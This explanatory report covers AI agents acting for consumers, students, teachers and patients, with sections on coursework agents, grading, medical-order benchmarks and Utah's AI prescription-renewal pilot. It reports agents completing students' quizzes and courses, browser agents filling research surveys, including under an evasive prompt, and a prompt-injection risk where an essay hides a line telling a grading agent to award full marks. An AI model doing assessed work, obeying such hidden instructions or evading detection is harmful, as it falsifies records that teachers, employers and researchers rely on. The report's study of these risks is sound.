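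Britain's digital regulators have since asked businesses to consider who is responsible when an agent goes wrong and how consumers can put things right. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that some respondents to the regulators' wider study of AI and consumers wanted traceable logs of what agents do. With such a log, a user could at least prove that they had asked for the 12th.

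### Whom the public would charge

SEON's October 2026 survey also asked who should be responsible if an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. The Paypers reports that 65% of the 885 people who gave an opinion named the company behind the agent, 14% themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% their bank or card provider. More than half of the sample gave no opinion, so those who named the company were about 28% of everyone surveyed.

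The question was also about fraud. A person whose agent pays a criminal is a victim, and may judge the company more harshly than a person whose agent picked the wrong Friday. Forrester asked about mistakes with purchases, which are closer to the ticket example, and likewise found that consumers expect the AI platform to be held responsible. Neither survey tested whether people would still hold the company responsible if the user had typed "next Friday" or approved the wrong date.

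## Assistants that act for students and teachers

A user loses nothing when an agent buys the right plane ticket for them. Coursework is often different, because students are supposed to learn by doing it. If an agent writes and submits a student's essay on the French Revolution, it defeats the purpose of the assignment, even if the essay is excellent.

Students do some tasks for the result, such as finding a deadline or booking a study room, and others for practice, which they get by doing the work themselves.

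Coursework often also shows other people what a student can do. An employer may take a good mark in statistics as evidence that a graduate can analyse data, but if an agent took the quizzes, the mark reflects the agent's ability. Students can perhaps decide to skip the practice and learn less, but they can't authorise an agent to earn the mark, because other people rely on it.

### Tasks that are hard to classify

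Formatting references is usually a chore with a useful result, and students have long used software for it. In a first-year course that teaches citation, though, formatting them is the exercise. Similarly, a student emailing a professor normally only needs the professor to receive a clear and polite request. Students in the OpenClaw experiment mainly wanted to see the email before it was sent. But in a language course, writing that email could be the homework. An agent can't distinguish these cases from the request alone, because the difference depends on what the course is meant to teach.

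A student can reasonably let an agent submit a finished essay, because the student learns nothing from pressing "Submit". The agent might still upload an old draft, which matters if the course accepts only one attempt. If the form asks the student to declare that the work is their own, they should make that declaration themselves.

Compulsory training is a more difficult case. If an agent clicks through an hour of laboratory safety slides for a student, the resulting certificate is a false record, even if the student already knows the material. The laboratory relies on that certificate when it lets the student handle acid. If the training is pointless, the student can reasonably ask the university to drop it or offer a short test instead.

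A disability can make delegation legitimate even in an exam. A student who can't use a keyboard or mouse might dictate each answer and have an agent type it, tick the box the student chooses and submit the paper, as a human scribe would. The student still does the work being assessed, unless the exam tests typing.

*Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning with AI, offers a more general test. Delegation can preserve learning if the student still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as acceptable reasoning or evidence, but it undermines learning if the student mainly accepts fluent answers. The test works well for a research project but is too lenient for beginners, since a child can frame a division problem correctly and never learn to divide. People who study a language on their own have no teacher to tell them which parts of the work to do themselves.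 *Good Fences Make Good Learning* by Song, Cho and colleagues, cited in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), is about how they choose.

### Agents that take the course

Teachers post readings and collect work through learning platforms such as Canvas. An agent with a student's login can use such a platform as the student would. Anna Mills, who teaches writing, tried this with Comet, Perplexity's browser, in a Canvas account that held no student data. Comet "jumped right into completing quizzes", she reports in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), once started, Comet continues without asking, whereas ChatGPT agent stops for approval before sensitive operations.

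In February 2026 a company called Companion released Einstein, an agent that needed no separate request for each quiz. The company's website promised that Einstein would log into Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers and submit homework automatically, according to Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein*. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* found that the company later replaced a promise to do assignments while students slept with an offer to prepare flashcards and study plans overnight.

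Einstein disappeared within about a week, and accounts of the reason differ. Its co-founder, Advait Paliwal, said Instructure had sent him a cease-and-desist letter, according to an Inside Higher Ed note quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in wind part 272* (2026). But he told Times Higher Education about a letter from CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights to Albert Einstein's name. He may have received both letters. A trademark complaint wouldn't stop anyone from selling the same product under another name.

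Students have plenty of alternatives to Einstein. *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Indian Express, describes agents that watch lecture videos, take tests and discuss the reading with classmates. More than half of American college students took at least one online class last year, and in many such classes they never meet the teacher, even by video. When the Times asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a paper for a student, none refused.

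A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in August 2026 that AI can complete "almost" all of the written assignments its undergraduates receive, as Spitalniak (2026) reports in *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*. But a coursework agent must also find the assignment and operate the course site.

Ianta and Stroulia (2026), in *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents*, measured how well agents do this. They set up a private copy of Canvas with invented courses and derived 45 tasks from the Canvas student guide. Three agents, all using GPT-5.5, each attempted all the tasks five times. The best agent, which worked from the text of each page, completed 85.3% of the tasks. Another worked from screenshots, and its success rate fell from 72.9% with large images to 34.7% with small ones.

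These figures measure the share of tasks for which Canvas received the right kind of request, not the share of a course that an agent can pass. For example, Ianta and Stroulia counted a task as done if text was submitted to the correct assignment, however poor the text was. They left out tasks that required uploading a file, which is how many students hand in essays. A student could also delegate some of the tasks, such as posting an announcement to a group, without missing any practice.

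The agents sometimes refused quizzes on ethical grounds, but not consistently. The most successful agent refused three or four tasks in each round, and the one using screenshots refused at most one. Once, it filled in every answer but declined to press "Submit", so the student only had to click the button. The third agent, OdoBot, never refused. It follows a map of the site made from earlier demonstrations and consults the model only for particular choices, so the model may have had less opportunity to object. It also couldn't complete most of the quizzes.

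Online surveys raise the same problem, because researchers want answers from people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial browser agents on a survey in February 2026. With a minimal prompt, Perplexity's agent completed the survey in all ten attempts, Claude's in five and Gemini's in none. With a prompt designed to be evasive, Perplexity's agent completed only two of ten and Claude's three, apparently because the prompt drew attention to the need for authentic answers. An agent may therefore be more likely to comply when a student simply asks it to finish a quiz than when the student asks it to avoid getting caught.

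### Attempts to keep agents out

An agent in a student's browser uses the student's account and computer, so the learning platform receives much the same clicks and text as it would from the student. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* warns that platforms currently can't detect this activity. Several platform companies told the New York Times that they could look for signs such as the time spent on a task, but had no fail-safe way to block agents. Blackboard, a competitor of Canvas, has bought an app that learns how each student types. This check might also lock out students who dictate their answers, unless the university makes an exception.

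AI companies could make detection easier by having their agents identify themselves, as some educators have asked. Perplexity objected that this "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". A platform might misuse information about a student's software, but a label with only the word "agent" would reveal very little.

In November 2025, California Virtual Campus, which offers online community college courses, was pressing Instructure to build tools that detect and block agents. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) records that Instructure had issued a brief statement on AI and academic honesty and was still working on the problem. *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a post on the Canvas forum, complained that Instructure had marked an earlier request "Will Not Consider".

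Instructure has made it easier for approved AI to work inside Canvas. In July 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI that lets students do an assignment as a conversation with a chatbot. The teacher sets the goals and, Instructure says, can see evidence of what each student learned. Campus Technology's *AI and Our Next Conversations in Higher Education* (2026) reports that the company was also building a standard connection between language models and its platform. An official connection can limit what an agent reads and does, which a shared password can't, but students can still open Comet instead.

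Universities have mostly put the responsibility on the account holder. The University of Iowa's guidance says giving an agent one's login breaks its acceptable use policy. The agent can then see the course's discussion posts and class list as well as the student's grades, so the student also shares information about classmates who never agreed to it. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* tells people not to open Canvas in an agentic browser the university hasn't approved.

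Such rules are hard to enforce. Teachers told the New York Times that administrators were often reluctant to punish students, partly because AI-detection software makes mistakes and so can't prove misconduct. Some teachers have instead changed how they assess students. Kathryn Kysar, who teaches online at a community college, now requires in-person exams for some classes and provides a paper dictionary. According to FlowingData, the Brown University economist Roberto Serrano gave a final exam in person after suspecting that students had used AI on the take-home midterm, and marks fell sharply. The drop fits his suspicion, though the final may also have been harder than the midterm.

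In-person exams take away some of the convenience that draws working parents to online courses. The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) therefore advises teachers to consider the type of course. It says students are likely to be most tempted to use an agent in required courses that don't interest them much, and less tempted in their major. An online statistics course at the City University of New York tried to reduce the temptation by basing part of the participation grade on posts in which students named the clearest and "muddiest" idea in each unit. An agent could easily invent a muddy idea, but students who lose nothing by admitting confusion have less reason to use one.

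Some scholars think the problem predates agents. In an interview quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Why go to class when you can just horse around* (2026), Kirschenbaum calls Einstein the inevitable result of treating higher education as a transaction. If students attend mainly to get a certificate, it makes sense for them to buy a program that gets it for them. Kirschenbaum, who serves on the Modern Language Association's AI task force, had raised concerns about such agents with his colleagues in October 2025.

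### What students learn when AI does the work

The best-known experiment on this question tested a chatbot that gave answers but took no actions. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, then the students solved practice problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

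The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups, which differed only in the resources they had during practice. One had notes and a textbook. Another also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer and had correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports the estimated effects used to calculate the scores below.

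| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points, though the size of that loss is uncertain (95% range roughly 1 to 10 points). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores. Judging either tutor by practice scores alone would therefore have been misleading.

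Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base harmed students mainly because they used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. It might also have taught them wrong methods, since it gave the correct answer only 51% of the time when asked "What is the answer?" Its errors lowered practice scores a great deal, but students did not clearly do worse on the exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base most often got wrong.

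Students with GPT Base did not realize that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. This makes it risky to leave the choice of what to delegate entirely to students. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that people misjudge what they know and therefore delegate knowledge work to AI poorly.

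GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would give fewer wrong answers, but that would not help much if the harm comes from skipping the work. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of studies, found no reliable difference in outcomes between versions of ChatGPT, although it compared only fairly old ones.

A newer trial suggests that even a tutor built into the course can do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. It compared sections of the same course and found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile if grades follow a bell curve. Participation on the learning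 platform fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated loss in grades was greater for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor took the place of other learning activities. If the courses gave marks for taking part in those activities, skipping them could also have directly caused part of the fall in grades. A student with access to a tutor doesn't necessarily delegate work to it, and may instead ask it for an explanation.

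None of these experiments tested an agent that logged in and submitted the work. The Turkish students at least had to ask about each problem and enter an answer, whereas a student with an agent may never see the problem and would probably learn no more than they did.

### Teachers who delegate

Teachers do many tasks only for the result, such as moving a deadline on every page of a course site. Instructure launched IgniteAI Agent for such work on 12 March 2026 and describes it as a way to automate complex workflows (Instructure, 2026). The agent can generate marking rubrics, create assignments and review discussion posts.

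Sources disagree on whether Canvas's IgniteAI Agent can grade student work. The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026) lists grading among the tasks professors can give it, while AI Productivity's *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading* reports that Instructure chose to exclude grading. The same article says the agent produces personalised feedback, so the distinction between what it does and grading may be less clear than the headline implies.

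The Martin Center argues that grading, though tedious, is how teachers learn about their students' development. A teacher who receives accurate marks from an agent knows who did badly, but may not know that half the class misunderstood the same sentence in the textbook. The agent could also report common errors, but only those it recognised.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish middle and high schools an AI support tool. Most of these teachers used it to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. Average academic performance did not change, but it fell among students whose teachers had been weaker before the experiment. FutureEd quotes Sungu's explanation that teachers were delegating the task "instead of doing the actual work".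 The study had not yet passed peer review. Like the experiments with students, it looked at material that AI generated, so it can't show what happens when an agent enters marks or writes to families.

Sungu and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person who makes a decision doesn't bear all of its downsides. In this case, the teacher saves an evening by giving the students a duller lesson.

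Some courses have responded with rules for how teachers use AI. In an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell, students endorsed a "Student Bill of AI Rights" that requires the instructor to personally complete any AI-generated assignment before assigning it. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) acknowledges that an AI-generated prompt helped shape the provisions. In the course described in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), agents draft materials and grade homework, but students don't see a draft until the instructor has reviewed it.

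Review matters even more when the agent can change records, because one mistake can affect a whole class. If the agent sorts the names but not the marks, nearly every student gets someone else's result. A teacher can correct the gradebook, but students may already have seen the marks, or another office may have used them to decide on a scholarship. One useful test, quoted in Government Technology, is to ask what would happen if the agent were wrong 10% of the time. That error rate would be tolerable if it meant slightly poor course suggestions, but not if it meant wrong financial aid amounts.

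A message to parents can't be corrected in the same way. If two pupils are called Daniel, the agent may disclose one boy's reading difficulties to the other's family. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act restricts how schools share such records. Ryan Lufkin of Instructure told Government Technology that some newer AI vendors lack experience with the law, though his company competes with some of them.

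Grading agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, since a pupil could hide a line in an essay instructing the agent to award full marks. A school can limit the damage by letting the agent propose marks without giving it a tool to enter or send them. The teacher then has to read some of the essays as well as the proposed marks, because an inflated mark looks the same in a list as an earned one.

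## Assistants that act in healthcare

Some actions in healthcare cannot be undone, such as giving a patient a tablet that they then swallow. Health assistants differ in how close they come to taking such an action. An assistant can inform, for instance by explaining what a drug does, or recommend that a particular patient keep taking it. It can also prepare an order or a message for someone else to approve, or execute the step itself by booking the appointment, sending the prescription or changing the medical record.

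### One refill request at four stages

A patient who asks an agent to "refill my blood pressure tablets" may need a refill or a renewal, and patients often don't know which. If the prescription has refills left, the pharmacy only has to dispense tablets that a prescriber has already authorised. If it has none left, someone has to renew the prescription, which means deciding that the patient should stay on the drug. An agent that treats a renewal as a routine reorder skips that medical decision.

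The table describes a patient who needs to renew a prescription for chlorthalidone, a diuretic that lowers blood pressure but can also disturb blood levels of potassium and sodium.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Who checks, and what | Loss if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explains that the prescription has run out and how to renew it | A pharmacist or nurse who takes the patient's call may ask how they feel | The patient never mentions that they have been dizzy |
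| Recommend | Advises staying on the same dose | A clinician compares the dose with recent blood pressure readings | A patient whose pressure is now too low carries on as before |
| Prepare | Drafts a 90-day renewal for a clinician to sign | The clinician compares the draft with blood tests and recent notes | The patient gets more of a drug that a specialist stopped last month |
| Execute | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy | The pharmacist checks the dose and the patient's other drugs | Nobody catches a clash with another drug before the patient takes both |

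The pharmacist's check can't replace the clinician's, because pharmacists and clinicians usually have different information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts a full medical record with a list of the drugs a patient has collected. The full record may include kidney function, electrolytes such as potassium, measured blood pressure and notes from a recent hospital stay. A drug a doctor has stopped can still look active in the pharmacy data.

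Some of what a clinician notices is in neither record. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while asking to renew a prescription. The clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. An assistant can ask about headaches too, but a patient filling in a form to get their tablets has a reason to answer quickly.

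The four stages describe how much an assistant does, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Booking a blood pressure check is an executed action but carries little risk. A chatbot that only informs could do far more harm by wrongly telling a patient they no longer need their tablets.

### What patients, carers and clinicians ask for

Three studies asked people what they want from a health assistant. None let participants use one that could book, order or prescribe, so the findings show what people imagine or prefer.

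For *Physicians’ and Patients’ Expectations From Digital Agents for Consultations* (2024), Färber, Schwabe and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians and 25 patients in Switzerland. The interviews took place between January and May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, although the paper presents its results as a guide to using technology like ChatGPT. The interviewers described three imaginary agents. One advises the physician silently during a consultation, one joins the conversation, and one supports the patient at home between appointments.

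All the patients liked the idea of the silent adviser, and most physicians would have welcomed it. About two thirds of the physicians rejected the agent that joins the conversation, because they feared losing their credibility, their authority over decisions and their patients' trust. Most patients liked this agent, and one liked the thought of having someone else on her side.

The actions that appealed to physicians were mostly clerical. Most saw potential in automatic recording and transcription of consultations, though some insisted on controlling what information reached the patient. Most were also open to receiving data from patients' devices but worried about having to respond to it all. Surveys of users tend to miss the work that delegation creates for other people. An assistant that sends a doctor a week of blood pressure readings saves the patient some effort but gives the doctor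 more work.

Carers also asked for little action. *Digital Support for Family Caregivers* (Schwedler, Ostermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 55 family carers in Germany, recruited through an online course platform in October and November 2025, about a hypothetical "AI care companion". Emotional support was the most popular function, at 25%. Early detection of overload received 20%, medication management and reminders 11%, and help with applications only 2%. The percentages for all the functions add up to 100, so they may be shares of answers rather than of people.

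About two thirds of these carers could imagine using such a companion, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how willing they were. Its abstract reports that 36% were clearly willing and 33% were reluctant or opposed, while its results section reports that 33% answered "definitely" and only 9% ruled it out. The carers' most common worry was bad advice. In the open answers, some wanted a connection to human experts, and one asked to be put through to a member of staff whenever the AI misunderstood.

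In the third study, *Generative AI Chatbot for Diabetes Management* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 24 Korean patients with diabetes each questioned a working chatbot for 20 minutes. It ran on GPT-4, drew its answers from vetted medical material and had no access to patients' records. In interviews afterwards, patients preferred to leave medication changes, insulin doses and the interpretation of test results to their doctors. One explained that her doctor had her medication history and all her blood sugar records.

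Yet some of the 643 questions they typed were requests for such decisions. One patient, whose blood sugar had been stable for five years, asked whether to stop using an insulin pump and switch to medication. People may know that a doctor should make the decision and still try the chatbot first, particularly when their next appointment is months away. The chatbot consistently referred questions about changing treatment to a clinician, and the four specialists who reviewed the conversations approved of this.

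One of those specialists made the clearest request for action. She doubted that a chatbot's advice could change patients' habits, but thought that it might build rapport by scheduling appointments and sending medication reminders. Another specialist pointed out that the chatbot often recommended protein-rich food, which can be risky for patients with kidney disease. An assistant that ordered groceries based on that advice would supply those patients with a week of potentially harmful meals.

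### Placing orders in a simulated hospital

*MedAgentBench* (2025) tests whether a model can place the right order for the right patient, whereas medical exam questions can show only whether it knows, for example, that low potassium needs treatment. The benchmark uses a simulated record system with more than 700,000 entries for 100 patients, and its 300 tasks fall into ten categories. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, two internal medicine physicians wrote the tasks, and the patient profiles come from anonymised Stanford records.

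In one type of task, the agent adjusts a patient's potassium replacement. It must find the latest potassium result, compare it with a threshold, work out the dose and write an order in the format the record system accepts. It has at most eight rounds of interaction for the whole task. An agent that knows the correct treatment can still fail by reading an old result or miscalculating the dose.

The original *MedAgentBench* study tested 12 models, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks. The study found large differences between task categories and concluded that the models were not yet ready to serve as highly reliable agents. All 12 models are now old, so the score is a historical baseline and a poor guide to what current models can do.

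Version 2 of the benchmark also makes it harder to compare results over time, because it gave agents better instructions, tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds a new instruction after each failure. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer test of agents in medical records, notes that the 300 tasks come from only ten templates. With an average of 30 tasks per template, one added instruction could correct a whole group of failures. The agent does get better at those tasks, but hospital work includes far more than ten kinds of task.

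The task instructions also remove much of the difficulty of a refill. When an instruction states the potassium threshold, the agent does not have to work out which test matters. When a patient types "Refill my blood pressure tablets", the agent has to recognise for itself that it should look for a potassium result and that the last one may be too old.

### A diagnostic chatbot with a doctor watching

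Most evidence from real patients comes from assistants with much less authority. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a system developed by Google, at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment.

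AMIE asked patients about their symptoms, then suggested possible diagnoses and, if they wanted, next steps to raise with their clinician. The clinician received a transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE also drafted plans for tests and treatment, but only the researchers saw them, and it could not order anything. In terms of the four stages, it informed patients and made tentative recommendations.

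A specialist in internal medicine supervised every conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if AMIE badly upset the patient, if its advice might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Nobody had to stop a conversation, but in three cases the supervisor stepped in with a remark: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

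This is an encouraging result for a feasibility study, but it can't show that serious problems are rare. Even if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The researchers had also excluded people who were pregnant or had mental health complaints, and triage staff had already ruled out emergencies. Having a doctor watch each chat saves no doctor's time, so a clinic would have to supervise much less closely for the system to be worth using.

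Among the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. Its first suggestion matched in 56%. A long list is useful to a doctor who is about to examine the patient, but an agent that acts on a diagnosis has to pick one. If AMIE had treated every patient for its first suggestion, it would have treated 44% of them for something other than their final diagnosis.

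Physicians who compared the treatment plans without knowing who had written them found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. A human check can also fail for ordinary reasons. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

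### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI can legally take part in decisions about renewals. Patients pick a drug from a list of their past prescriptions and answer clinical questions, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). If the AI finds a renewal appropriate, the system is designed to send it straight to the pharmacy, while uncertain cases go to a physician. Each renewal cost $4 at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

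The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs that treat long-term conditions. Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new drug or change a treatment. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

For now, the AI only prepares prescription renewals. In the first of the pilot's three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Physicians were originally meant to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI would handle that class alone. In May 2026, when the state published results for the first five months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

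The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It passed the other 28% to a physician, and the reviewers considered 69% of these referrals appropriate. Out of 100 requests, then:

- the AI recommended about 65 renewals that the physician also supported;
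- it recommended 6 or 7 that the physician did not support;
- it rightly referred about 19 to a physician;
- it referred about 9 that it could have handled itself.

The 6 or 7 matter most, because without the review they would have gone to the pharmacy, though they weren't necessarily dangerous. The Office of AI Policy says on its public page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disagreements reported in roughly the first three months carried no risk, a minor risk or a minor-to-moderate one. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Testers hired to attack the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users.

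Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the physicians who judged the AI worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. Agreement between the physicians and the AI is also a weak test if the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, since people tend to approve plans that look right. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide on the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendations.

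Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company had reviewed those cases itself, and results from urgent care are weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals.

### What the AI doesn't know about the patient

Doctronic's AI can decide whether to renew a prescription from a pharmacy history and the patient's answers, without the full medical record. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considers whether to require that record. The Office accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit.

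The office nevertheless decided against a strict requirement. Its first reason is that refill decisions in ordinary practice are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague handle queues of refill requests with limited review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. But an emergency refill supplies a patient until they can reach a doctor, while a 90-day renewal may replace the appointment.

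Its second reason is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. The same memorandum undermines this argument, because it asks Doctronic to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and to add safeguards for several drugs still on the list. Laboratory results matter for chlorthalidone, for example, since the memorandum asks for a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90, to check electrolytes and blood pressure.

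The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their record or take a free video appointment, and would note the reasons of those who declined. A strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help, since 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The compromise lets them take part, but the patients the AI has the least information about may also be the ones no doctor is following.

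Consumer chatbots, by contrast, can have more information about a patient but less authority to act on it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps, and said that it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot with such access could find the potassium result that a pharmacy history lacks and suggest that the patient ask about it, but it can't prescribe. The risk grows if the user also gives the assistant access to an email account or a browser. It could then request the refill through a clinic's website, but it could also send a diagnosis to the wrong person.

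### Missed tablets and missed warnings

Horvitz's calculation of when an assistant should act gave doing nothing a value of zero. But doing nothing harms a patient who is about to run out of blood pressure tablets, and the case for letting an AI renew prescriptions is based on that harm. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can answer within minutes. People in rural areas would also avoid a long drive.

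The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. These figures don't show how much of the problem faster renewals would solve, since people also skip tablets because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. The office said on its page about the pilot that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it would measure most of them in later phases.

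Opponents mainly fear what the AI will miss. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks. Others worry that people with an addiction could trick the system, though excluding controlled drugs reduces that danger. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the planned phases, under which human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". A doctor who reviews only occasional cases can find a pattern of errors but can't stop a particular wrong prescription.

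Both sides have a point, and whether an AI should renew a prescription probably depends on the drug and the patient. A 30-day renewal for someone who had a normal blood test last month carries little risk and prevents a gap in treatment. A third consecutive 90-day renewal for someone no clinician has seen in a year is harder to defend. Limiting how many times the AI can renew a prescription before a clinician sees the patient would keep most of the benefit.

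### Regulation and liability

Utah's pilot depends on the state's promise not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, which includes safety and privacy protections (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*).

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. In its reply, the department (2026) promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight.

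In January the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, declined to comment and said that the matter was outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, although state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Its decision not to intervene doesn't mean that the agency has approved the system or found it safe. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said that the agency might defer to the states or might later require the technology to comply with federal rules.

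Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programmes for testing new technology and have not settled who oversees clinical AI.

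A patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal would face much the same question of who is responsible as someone who ends up with the wrong plane ticket, but with far more to lose. As long as a physician authorises every renewal, the patient can at least point to a professional who owed them a duty of care. Once the AI acts alone, no individual has made the decision. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician.

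In its terms of service, however, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that using the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would normally be $200. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause without replacing it and stop applying the cap to renewals under the pilot. The office argued that a company whose AI helps to issue prescriptions is exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors are liable.
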